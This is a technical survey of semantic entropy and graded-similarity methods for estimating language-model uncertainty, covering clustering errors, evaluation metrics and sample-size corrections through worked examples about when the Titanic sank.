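# Graded similarity instead of yes-or-no equivalence in sampling-based uncertainty estimates for language models

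## How sampled answers become an uncertainty score

Uncertainty estimation methods for language models try to give each answer a score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system can use this score to decide whether to decline a question, pass it to a person, or look something up before replying. One family of methods samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they can vary, and measures how much they disagree. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and always answers Paris, there is no disagreement, but if it answers Naples, then Rome, then Berlin, it is probably guessing.

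Semantic entropy is the best-known member of this family. It is the entropy of the distribution over meanings among a model's sampled answers, with answers that share a meaning grouped into one cluster. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave it its usual form in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Both papers tested it on models that are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, still treat it as the established estimator for uncertainty about meaning. Semantic entropy depends on a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Other methods replace that decision with a graded similarity, a number usually between 0 and 1 for how close the two answers are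 in meaning.

### Wording and meaning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of these:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, so the obvious measure of a model's uncertainty is the entropy over its possible answers.

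These probabilities are for strings of tokens, and many strings can have the same meaning. If a model splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", the entropy is positive even though the only uncertainty is about wording, which a user wouldn't care about.

Kuhn and colleagues show the size of the effect with three answers that have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 once the first two count as one answer. What disappears in that step is easy to identify. As long as every string has exactly one meaning, the entropy over strings splits into two parts:

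$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + H(\text{strings} \mid \text{meanings})$$

The last term is the average entropy of the wording within a meaning. In the second Paris case, it makes up about two thirds of the 0.94.

Wording could still be a useful signal if models phrased things more erratically when they were about to be wrong. Liang and colleagues measured the wording term separately on question-answering data and found that it correlated only weakly with correctness, which reasonably supports leaving it out, at least for short factual answers.

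Long answers also look improbable merely because they are long, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability over tokens instead of summing it. Farquhar and colleagues do this too, though they concede that the practice has little theoretical justification.

A model can produce too many strings for anyone to list and sort by meaning, so these methods sample a handful of answers instead. Likely answers turn up more often than unlikely ones, and another program can compare the meanings of the sampled texts.

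### From ten answers to one number

Suppose a model gets the question "When did the Titanic sink?" ten times and answers "1912" five times, "April 1912" four times and "1913" once. (The ship sank in April 1912.)

The variety of such answers depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly generation favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 1, the model's own probabilities apply unchanged, while lower temperatures shift sampling towards its most likely answer. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1, excluding very unlikely tokens. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and grade that answer as right or wrong.

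It is unclear how much the sampling temperature matters. The 2023 paper got its best results at 0.5, because lower values gave too little variety and higher ones too many bad answers. At 1.5, much of the output was nonsense, and the program that compared meanings was right only 61% of the time. The 2024 paper reports no great sensitivity to the details of sampling. This may be because it used models tuned to follow instructions, while the earlier paper used raw pre-trained ones.

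The next step is to compare the sampled answers. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier reads a pair of texts and labels it entailment, neutral or contradiction. Bidirectional entailment counts two answers as equivalent when each entails the other. The input must include the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a classifier much smaller than the largest model whose answers it compared. For most of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues instead prompted GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, to make the same judgement.

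"April 1912" entails "1912", but "1912" does not strictly entail "April 1912", since a ship that sank in 1912 could have sunk in June. For one task, checking single claims in generated biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore adopted a looser test, called "non-defeating", in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this test, "1912" and "April 1912" count as the same answer, and "1913" counts as a different one. This section assumes that outcome for now, but under the strict test "1912" and "April 1912" can count as different answers, which has a large effect on the score.

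The pairwise verdicts then have to become groups. A meaning cluster is a group of sampled answers that the test judges to mean the same, and the algorithm builds clusters greedily:

1. The first answer opens a cluster.
2. The algorithm compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster.
3. If the test succeeds, the answer joins that cluster; if it fails everywhere, the answer opens a new one.

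Checking one member of a cluster is enough if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive in principle, but a classifier's outputs may not be. This method is called hard clustering because each answer belongs to exactly one cluster. In the Titanic example, "1912" starts a cluster that grows to nine answers, and "1913" is alone in another.

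With token probabilities to hand, the next step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Writing $P(C_i \mid x)$ for the rescaled probability of cluster $C_i$, semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\, \ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

The 2024 version includes the rescaling. The 2023 paper instead averaged $-\ln p$ over the observed clusters, so the two formulas can give different numbers for the same ten answers.

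Discrete semantic entropy does without token probabilities. It takes the share of sampled answers in each cluster, $n_i/M$ for $n_i$ answers out of $M$, and puts that share into the same formula. For the Titanic answers the shares are 0.9 and 0.1:

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.325$$

Ten answers in a single cluster would score 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings would score $\ln 10$, about 2.303. So 0.325 is low, as it should be when only one answer in ten differs in meaning from the rest.

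Farquhar and colleagues needed the discrete version for GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities at the time, and found that it worked about as well as the full version. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used it with open models, whose probabilities are available, and noted that it avoids the problems caused by answers of different lengths.

The score describes the question, not any one answer. A score of 0.325 applies equally to "1912" and "1913" and doesn't show which is wrong. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) therefore distinguishes uncertainty, which is the spread of the answers to a question, from confidence, which belongs to a particular answer.

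A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. If the model had learned the wrong year in training and answered "1913" ten times, the score would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. The share of a model's errors that are confabulations varies by task and by model. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 estimators of many types on four benchmarks and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak. They had to use older models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) because one of the benchmarks consists of human annotations of those models' outputs.

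### Two parts that can change separately

Lin and colleagues describe sampling-based methods as three steps: generate answers, score the similarity of every pair, and compute an uncertainty score from those similarities. The last two steps are separate choices. A comparison function scores each pair of answers, and these scores form a table called the similarity matrix. An aggregation rule then turns the matrix into one uncertainty score.

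In semantic entropy the comparison function is bidirectional entailment, which returns yes or no. Clustering followed by entropy is the aggregation rule. For the Titanic answers the full matrix has ten rows and ten columns, with a block of ones where the nine matching answers meet, a single one where "1913" meets itself, and zeros elsewhere. (Greedy clustering fills in only as much of it as it needs.)

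The comparison function can return a graded score instead of a yes or no. A crude option is word overlap, which divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "1912" and "April 1912" score 1/2. "1912" and "1913" score 0, which seems fair. But "1912" and "The Titanic sank in 1912" score only 1/5, although they give the same answer to the question. Another option is an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. Closeness between vectors then stands for closeness in meaning. An NLI model can also supply graded scores, because it computes a probability for each of its three labels. The yes-or-no test keeps only the most probable label.

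The aggregation rule can also be changed while the matrix stays the same. Kuhn and colleagues also tried counting clusters. The count is 2 for the Titanic answers and would still be 2 if they had split five against five, whereas the entropy would rise from 0.325 to 0.693. In their tests, the count did worse than semantic entropy.

Papers in this field often change the comparison function and the aggregation rule together. When a new method swaps an NLI model for embeddings, replaces clusters with an average, and then beats semantic entropy, that result alone doesn't show which change helped. The two parts also depend on each other. A graded comparison function helps only if the aggregation rule can use intermediate values, because a clustering rule that needs a yes or no must turn a similarity of 0.5 into one or the other. Lin and colleagues varied the two parts separately, testing three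 comparison functions with each of three aggregation rules, and found that the choice of comparison function made more difference. But their three rules are similar, since all treat the answers as points in a weighted network, so the result is weaker evidence about rules that differ more.

### How researchers judge a score

To test an uncertainty score, researchers run it on questions with known answers, label each of the model's answers right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones got higher scores. They mostly use three measures for this.

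AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. Computing AUROC requires a right-or-wrong label for every answer.

AUARC simulates a system that refuses the questions it is most uncertain about. It is the accuracy on the remaining questions, averaged over all rejection rates. Farquhar and colleagues call nearly the same quantity AURAC. Its scale depends on the model's ability. When Lin and colleagues tested LLaMA, a 2023 model, on trivia questions, rejecting at random gave an AUARC of 61% and rejecting perfectly gave 87%, so any informative uncertainty score had an AUARC between those values.

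PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, removes that dependence by measuring how much of the best possible gain in quality comes from rejecting the most uncertain outputs:

$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{\text{score}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}{AUC_{\text{perfect}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $AUC$ is the area under a curve of average quality against the share rejected. In the LLaMA case, an AUARC of 74% would be halfway between random and perfect, giving a PRR of 0.5. A negative PRR means that the score does worse than chance.

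Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, used PRR for translation and speech recognition, where an output can be partly good. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) notes that PRR has an advantage over AUROC because it accepts quality scores on a continuous scale. That paper computes PRR only until half the outputs are rejected, arguing that few real systems would reject more. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when a language-model agent should defer, uses the same cut-off, while Agnimo and colleagues continue to full rejection. PRR values from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers used the same cut-off.

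All three measures depend only on how a score ranks the answers, so doubling every score would not change them. A method can therefore do well on all three even if a single score means nothing by itself. Whether 0.325 is low enough to trust the model's answer about the Titanic depends on the scores for other questions and how often the model answers those questions correctly.

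## How a yes-or-no judgement distorts the score

The Titanic answers scored 0.325 on the assumption that "1912" and "April 1912" count as the same answer. Under strict bidirectional entailment they do not, because "1912" leaves the month open. Under the strict rule, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) takes over from earlier work, a neutral label in either direction is enough to keep two answers apart. The ten answers then form three clusters, with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and discrete semantic entropy becomes

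$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.943$$

The answers are the same as before, and nine of the ten still give the right year, yet the score has nearly tripled. It now exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.693, which is the score when a model's answers split five to five between two incompatible years. A system that rejects the most uncertain questions first would reject the Titanic question before the evenly split one.

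Strict clustering worsens AUROC, AUARC and PRR because it changes how the questions rank. These metrics would stay the same if it raised every question's score by the same amount. But it raises the score of the Titanic question more than that of "What is the capital of France?", because only the Titanic question invites an optional detail, the month.

### False splits and false merges

The size of the jump follows from a general property of entropy. Suppose a cluster holds a share $p$ of the answers and breaks in two, with a fraction $a$ of its members in one part. The score then rises by

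$$p \, \left[ -a \ln a - (1-a) \ln (1-a) \right]$$

For the Titanic answers, $p$ is 0.9 and $a$ is 5/9, so the score rises by 0.618. Splitting a cluster in two can add at most $p \ln 2$, which happens when the parts are equal. Merging two clusters removes the same amount that splitting them would add. If the classifier wrongly matched "1913" with "1912", the original score would fall from 0.325 to zero and no longer show any disagreement.

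False splits make a model look less certain than it is, and false merges make it look more certain. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) both point this out. In practice, a false split may send a right answer to a person for a needless check, while a false merge may let a wrong answer through.

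Critics of semantic entropy mostly complain about false splits. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives three pairs of answers that the strict test separates. In one, the answers are "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body", and the test apparently separates them because of the words "in the body". In another, both answers describe mammals as warm-blooded and hairy, but one adds "like humans and dogs". In the third, both describe heated ice melting and then boiling, but they present the information in a different order.

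*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three answers are Earth, two are Saturn and one is Mars, so there should be three clusters, but bidirectional entailment produces five. "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but the classifier finds no entailment in the other direction, because the shorter answer contains no denial. A careful reader would find one, since only one planet can be third. The two extra clusters raise the discrete score from 1.01 to 1.56, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six answers.

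These chosen examples don't show how often the test fails. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 samples from each of two datasets by hand and found the test right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and about 95% of the time on questions about a passage. But each score depends on several comparisons. Ten answers that all mean the same need nine comparisons under the greedy algorithm, and if each had an independent 7.3% chance of failing, at least one would fail on about half of such questions. A single failure raises the score from 0 to 0.325, as if one of the ten answers had really been different. The actual share of questions affected is probably lower, since many short answers are word-for-word identical and errors tend to cluster on awkward questions.

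More recently, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked finished clusters instead of pairs. Claude 4.5 judged whether each cluster held one meaning and whether different clusters held different meanings, and people reviewed its judgements. The clustering was 94% accurate on short answers. Most of the errors put wordy refusals with the same meaning, such as answers beginning "I am not sure, but...", into separate clusters. These errors may do little harm, because they raise the uncertainty score on questions where the answers already express uncertainty.

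Grewal and colleagues also use detection rates to argue that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. For each method, they picked the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones on a set of real user queries. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy accepted 65% of the right answers, while their own score, based on average embedding similarity, accepted 78%. They interpret this gap as a sign that semantic entropy treats too many right answers as uncertain. But semantic entropy also accepted fewer of the wrong answers, 17% against 26%. A stricter threshold would produce both differences by itself, so these figures don't show that false splits caused them.

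### Clusters that depend on the order of the answers

Hard clustering needs a relation that sorts answers into separate groups. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, gives three conditions for such a relation: every answer matches itself, a match holds in both directions, and matching is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Logical equivalence meets all three. A classifier's judgements may not be transitive, and the looser "non-defeating" test, which matches "1912" with "April 1912", is not transitive even with a perfect classifier.

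Take the answers "April 1912", "1912" and "June 1912". Each month entails the year and contradicts nothing in it, so "1912" matches both of the others. But "April 1912" and "June 1912" contradict each other. The greedy algorithm compares a new answer only with the first member of each cluster, so the result depends on which answer comes first:

- If "1912" comes first, both months join it. There is one cluster and the score is 0.
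- If "April 1912" comes first, "1912" joins it and "June 1912" has to open a cluster of its own. The score is 0.637.
- If "June 1912" comes first, "1912" joins that instead, and the score is again 0.637.

The answers are independent samples, so every order is equally likely. The same three answers therefore score 0 a third of the time and 0.637 otherwise.

The effect doesn't disappear with ten answers. Suppose the model says "1912" five times, "April 1912" four times and "June 1912" once:

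| First answer sampled | Chance | Cluster sizes | Discrete score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| "April 1912" | 40% | 9 and 1 | 0.325 |
| "June 1912" | 10% | 6 and 4 | 0.673 |

In the last row, all five answers of "1912" end up with the one wrong month, simply because it got there first.

A perfect strict test would always put these dates into three clusters, which avoids the problem but creates more splits. In practice the classifier makes mistakes, and Kuhn and colleagues concede that their clusters might depend on the order of comparison, though they saw no noticeable problem from this when they inspected the outputs. They did not measure how often the order changed the clusters, and nobody else appears to have published a rate. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the shortcut of comparing each new answer with a single representative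 of each cluster.

The nearest measurement comes from a different task, judging the quality of texts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested how consistently four language models did this on four criteria. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of the judgements checked for transitivity violated it, depending on the model and criterion, yet between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one violation. These numbers don't carry over to judgements of equivalence, but they show that a low overall rate of violations can still affect a large share of cases, which someone reading a few outputs could easily miss.

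One way to remove the dependence on order is to merge every chain of matches into one cluster, as *HEDGE* (2025) does for models that answer questions about images. Under the looser test, this would always put the three dates in one cluster, wrongly grouping April with June. *HEDGE* itself uses the strict test and adds a filter against merging contradictory answers.

Liu instead treats each verdict as a random draw. Two equivalent answers get a "yes" with one probability and two different answers with another, and the algorithm looks for the clusters that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Liu proves that the estimated entropy converges to the right value as the number of answers grows. Ten answers are far from that limit, and the method also needs a known or estimated number of clusters. Repeated answers add another problem. If a classifier wrongly separates "1912" from "April 1912" once,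 it will do so for all twenty such pairs in the Titanic example, so comparing the same two strings again can't correct the error.

### Where to put the cut-off

Researchers have to choose a rule for turning an NLI model's three probabilities into a yes or no. *Sample then Identify* (2024) requires entailment to be the most probable label in both directions. Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, require an entailment probability of at least 0.5 in both directions. If the classifier gives entailment 0.45, neutral 0.40 and contradiction 0.15 in both directions, the answers match under the first rule but not the second.

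With a cut-off at 0.5, raising the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 can move the Titanic score from 0.943 to 0.325, while raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 leaves the score unchanged. A probability just above the cut-off therefore has the same effect as one close to 1.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limits each pair of answers to 100 tokens in some of its runs, trimming the longer text first. If two long answers differed only near the end, the trimming could remove the difference and cause a false merge.

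Embeddings also need a cut-off for hard clustering. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, worked with five languages and grouped answers whose cosine exceeded 0.75, a cut-off based on an evaluation by native speakers. Abdaljalil and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.95.

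Grewal and colleagues report cosines of 0.974 for their mitochondria pair, 0.927 for the mammals pair and 0.893 for the ice pair. All three pairs would match at a cut-off of 0.75, but only the mitochondria pair would match at 0.95, so two of the three false splits that motivated the move to embeddings would return. This comparison is rough because the studies used different embedding models, and a cosine of 0.9 need not mean the same degree of similarity in each. A cut-off from one study therefore can't simply be reused in another.

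Abdaljalil and colleagues tested cosine cut-offs of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for grouping answers on four question-answering datasets. AUROC improved on all four as the cut-off rose to 0.95, then got worse above that. However, they also graded an answer as correct when its embedding had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference answer, which may partly explain why 0.95 worked best for grouping. The results are good evidence that the choice of cut-off matters, but weaker evidence that meanings change at 0.95.

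Other researchers use data to set the cut-off. *HEDGE* tunes its cosine cut-off to maximise AUROC. Raveendran and colleagues limit the average distance between a cluster's members and its most central answer. They search for the best limit between 0.10 and 0.50, separately for each model and dataset. For a single pair of answers, those distances correspond to cosines of 0.995 and 0.875. The selected limits tended to be tighter for Falcon-7B-Instruct than for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

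Tuning the cut-off to maximise AUROC requires right-or-wrong labels, which semantic entropy otherwise does not need. It also selects the clusters that best predict errors, which may not be the ones that best reflect meaning.

One could instead compare clusters with those that people make. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* did this for two very different methods: bidirectional entailment with a prompted language model, and embedding clusters with a distance cut-off of 0.075. The paper reports six agreement figures for each method, and on five of them the methods were within 0.04 of each other. Agreement with people may therefore do little to narrow the choice of method, even though that choice can change the score for a particular question.

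### Longer answers form more clusters

Two answers entail each other only if each contains everything the other does, which becomes less likely as answers get longer. Suppose a correct answer has an even chance of including each of three true details. There are eight possible versions, and two sampled answers have the same content only one time in eight. A strict test that made no errors would sort ten such answers into about six clusters on average, even though all ten are correct and none contradicts another.

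Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, questions with longer answers tended to have more clusters. The rank correlation between average answer length and number of clusters was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two put the questions in exactly the same order. The answers were still short by ordinary standards. Across five datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words and Phi-3-mini 4.9, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B.

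The correlation alone does not show that the extra clusters are false splits, because a model may write more when a question is hard, and hard questions also produce more real disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, found an average of 3.89 clusters on trivia questions their model got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right. Separating the two explanations would require checking by hand whether the extra clusters on longer answers differ in meaning. Still, the definition of mutual entailment gives a clear reason to expect at least some false splits.

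When each of $n$ answers has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln n$. Ten answers then score 2.303 whether they are ten accounts of the same event with different details or ten incompatible guesses. If many questions reach this maximum, the score can't rank them. Semantic entropy with token probabilities still varies in this situation, but only because it again measures the entropy over strings, including the differences in wording that clustering was supposed to remove.

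Nguyen and colleagues found that their graded score outperformed semantic entropy by the most on questions with many clusters, which fits this account. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) also reports difficulties with free-form text. In preliminary tests, clustering by bidirectional entailment put texts into separate classes, and the researchers concluded that it did not work for their purpose.

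### How far apart the meanings are

Even if every cluster were correct, semantic entropy would use only the clusters' probabilities, not what the clusters say or how close they are in meaning. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two models that each give ten answers to the same question. Both sets of answers form three clusters with the same sizes and probabilities, so their semantic entropy is identical. But the first model's answers have little to do with each other, while the second model's are closely related and include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", two mathematicians. Nikitin and colleagues argue that the second model should get a lower uncertainty score because it is fairly confident that these are good answers.

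Kolmogorov and Laplace were different people, though. If the question is who proved a certain theorem, and only one of them did, a model that alternates between the two names has narrowed down the candidates but not identified the answer. If the task is to name someone who worked on probability, both names are correct and the disagreement is harmless. The names are equally similar in both cases, so their similarity can't determine which score is appropriate.

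Nikitin and colleagues give a second, more convincing example. Hard clustering separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". A granny smith is an apple, so those two answers can both be true, like "1912" and "April 1912". *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) similarly describes the general limitation that hard clustering can't distinguish related but non-equivalent answers from unrelated ones.

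Similar answers can be compatible or contradictory. "April 1912" and "1913" are both close to "1912", but only "1913" contradicts it. A graded score that lowers the uncertainty for "April 1912" and "1912" corrects the mistake of treating them as different answers. If it also lowers the uncertainty for "1913" and "1912", it hides a real disagreement.

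## The case for keeping discrete meanings

Hard clusters have a clear advantage over graded scores when two answers look similar but mean different things. If the equivalence test works, "1912" and "1913" go into different clusters, and the disagreement counts in full. Someone who asks when the Titanic sank usually needs the right year, and 1913 is wrong even though it is close. AUROC and AUARC also require every answer to be labelled right or wrong.

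Cluster shares are also easy to interpret. If nine of ten sampled answers are 1912, then 0.9 estimates how often the model gives that answer, and the probability that two new answers agree is about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An average similarity of 0.82 is harder to interpret, because it could mean that 82% of the pairs match exactly and the rest have nothing in common, or that every pair is fairly similar.

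A person can also check the clusters by reading them. If 0.943 seems too high for the Titanic question, a reader can see from the three clusters that it is high because the test separated "1912" from "April 1912".

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) builds a decision procedure on such readable verdicts. The program keeps the model's answer at temperature 0. It then gets one or two more answers from a different prompt or a different model and compares them with the first using a fixed yes-or-no rule. It acts only if they all match and otherwise passes the case to a person. The rule uses no randomness or further model calls, so anyone can rerun it on the stored answers and reach the same decision. Chejarla concedes that other methods could store their samples and thresholds too. The advantage of the yes-or-no rule is that the record shows which two answers differed, a reason that a person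 can check.

The procedure also avoids clusters that depend on the order of the answers, because it always compares with the same first answer. Its rule for dates treats a missing month as a wildcard, so "1912" matches both "April 1912" and "June 1912". But if the first answer is "1912" and the other two are April and June, the procedure reports agreement. (Chejarla specified the date rule but did not evaluate it in the experiments.)

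On this view, the distortions described so far have causes other than discreteness itself. Ten answers may be too few to estimate the entropy well, or the equivalence test may be inaccurate. Researchers can work on both problems without giving up clusters.

### Meanings that ten answers miss

False splits raise the score, but small samples tend to lower it. Suppose a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. The true entropy is 0.199. A set of ten samples misses the rarer answer with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and then the score is 0. The other sets of ten overrepresent the rarer answer and score too high, but the average score is still too low.

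*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* borrows a remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. The key quantity is $f_1$, the number of clusters that contain only one answer. Many such clusters suggest that further sampling would turn up new meanings. With $n$ answers in $k$ clusters, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage and the resulting number of meanings are

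$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \widehat{|S|} = \frac{k}{\hat C} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

Under the looser test, the Titanic answers form two clusters, and one of them contains only "1913". Coverage is therefore 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 20/9, or about 2.2.

Good–Turing coverage is the probability that the next answer has a meaning already seen, but the second formula treats it as the share of all meanings that the sample contains. The two are equal if all meanings are equally likely. The missing meanings are usually rare, however, so the true number of meanings may well be higher than the formula's estimate.

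The next step corrects the entropy. Writing $\hat p_i$ for the share of answers in cluster $i$, the estimator that the ecologists Chao and Shen proposed is

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln (\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

Multiplying each share by $\hat C$ sets aside some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability $\hat C \hat p_i$ appears at least once in $n$ answers. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings that did appear, to make up for similar ones that did not. In the Titanic example, the shares of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.09. The denominator is almost 1 for the first and 0.61 for the second, so the score becomes

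$$0.171 + \frac{0.217}{0.611} \approx 0.526$$

Applied to the other cases, the correction gives:

| Ten answers | Cluster sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, looser test | 9 and 1 | 0.325 | 0.526 |
| Titanic, strict test | 5, 4 and 1 | 0.943 | 1.087 |
| Two incompatible years, evenly split | 5 and 5 | 0.693 | 0.694 |

The correction can't undo a false split. Under the strict test, the Titanic question still scores higher than a question on which the model's answers are divided evenly between two years.

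The Good–Turing count is undefined when all ten answers differ, because $n - f_1$ is then zero. The paper therefore proposes a hybrid count, the larger of the Good–Turing count and a graded count that Lin and colleagues derived from entailment probabilities. When all the answers differ, the hybrid uses the graded count alone. The hybrid entropy replaces $\hat C$ in the formula with $k$ divided by the hybrid count.

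The paper tested this by treating semantic entropy computed from 100 answers as the true value. In all 20 combinations of five models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and four datasets, the hybrid entropy from ten answers had a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected score. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the error fell by 52% to 64%. But the 100 answers went through the same equivalence test, so any false splits affect the reference value too. The comparison shows that the correction predicts the score that more samples would give, but that score may still be wrong.

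The correction can also overshoot. On three questions, one of the models happened to give a very rare answer among its first ten, and the hybrid entropy came out at least ten times too high, even with 100 answers. The same could happen in the Titanic example. If the model gave "1913" by mistake only once in a thousand answers, the true entropy would be 0.008, and the correction would raise the score from 0.325, further from the true value.

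The paper also compared how well 11 methods detect wrong answers on three of the datasets. It turned their pairwise wins on AUROC into strength ratings, much as in chess, and gave a 95% interval for each method's rank:

| Method | Graded comparisons | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Graded count (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy (Nikitin and colleagues) | Yes | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count | In part | 1–4 |
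| Entropy over strings, ignoring meaning | No | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | In part | 4–5 |
| Pairwise similarity score (Nguyen and colleagues), using word overlap | Yes | 6 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy, Chao–Shen entropy, cluster count, Good–Turing count | No | 7–11 |

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* presents the hybrid count as an easily interpreted method that competes with more complex ones. This is true, but the hybrid count relies partly on a graded score. The two corrections that use only clusters, the Good–Turing count and the Chao–Shen entropy, rank in the bottom group with the uncorrected methods. Better estimation therefore made discrete semantic entropy more accurate, but there is little sign that it improved error detection until graded comparisons were added.

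When all ten answers differ, the hybrid entropy is higher for a graded count of 3 (3.73) than for a graded count of 10 (3.54), although fewer meanings should indicate less uncertainty. This may be one reason why the count ranks above the entropy.

The source of the samples matters as well as their number. Chejarla tested discrete semantic entropy with eight open-weight models on 6,000 questions. Taking some of the samples from a second model raised AUROC by 1.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the sample size. When a model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong, a second sample from the same model repeated the error in 41% to 77% of cases, depending on the task, while a model from another family repeated it in 19% to 44%. The improvement in AUROC did not require graded similarity. Graded scores might improve just as much, since they also miss errors that every sample shares, but the study did not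 include them.

### Changing the equivalence test

The clearest evidence against blaming discreteness comes from computer code. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models from OpenAI and Google write programs for 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. They sampled ten programs per problem in addition to the original answer, then clustered the programs in the usual way, with an NLI model. On Python and SQL, over 80% of the problems ended up with a single cluster, so the entropy was zero whether or not the programs worked.

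NLI models are trained on ordinary sentences, and two programs for the same problem can look almost identical while behaving differently. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" may be enough to break a program. Bouchard and colleagues therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. They changed only the comparison function and kept the greedy clustering and the entropy formula.

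| Language | AUROC, NLI clusters | AUROC, clusters by program behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53 (0.74 for one model) | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

The judge predicts, without running the programs, how they would behave. Bouchard and colleagues ran some of them afterwards to check its predictions. In 96% of the Python clusters with more than one member, all the programs gave the same outputs on the tests. False splits were more common. The judge placed 10% to 18% of the Python programs and 42% to 45% of the correct SQL queries outside the main cluster for their behaviour. These false-split rates are upper limits, since two programs may agree on every test and still differ elsewhere. AUROC on SQL still stayed well above chance, so an equivalence test with many false splits can produce a useful ranking.

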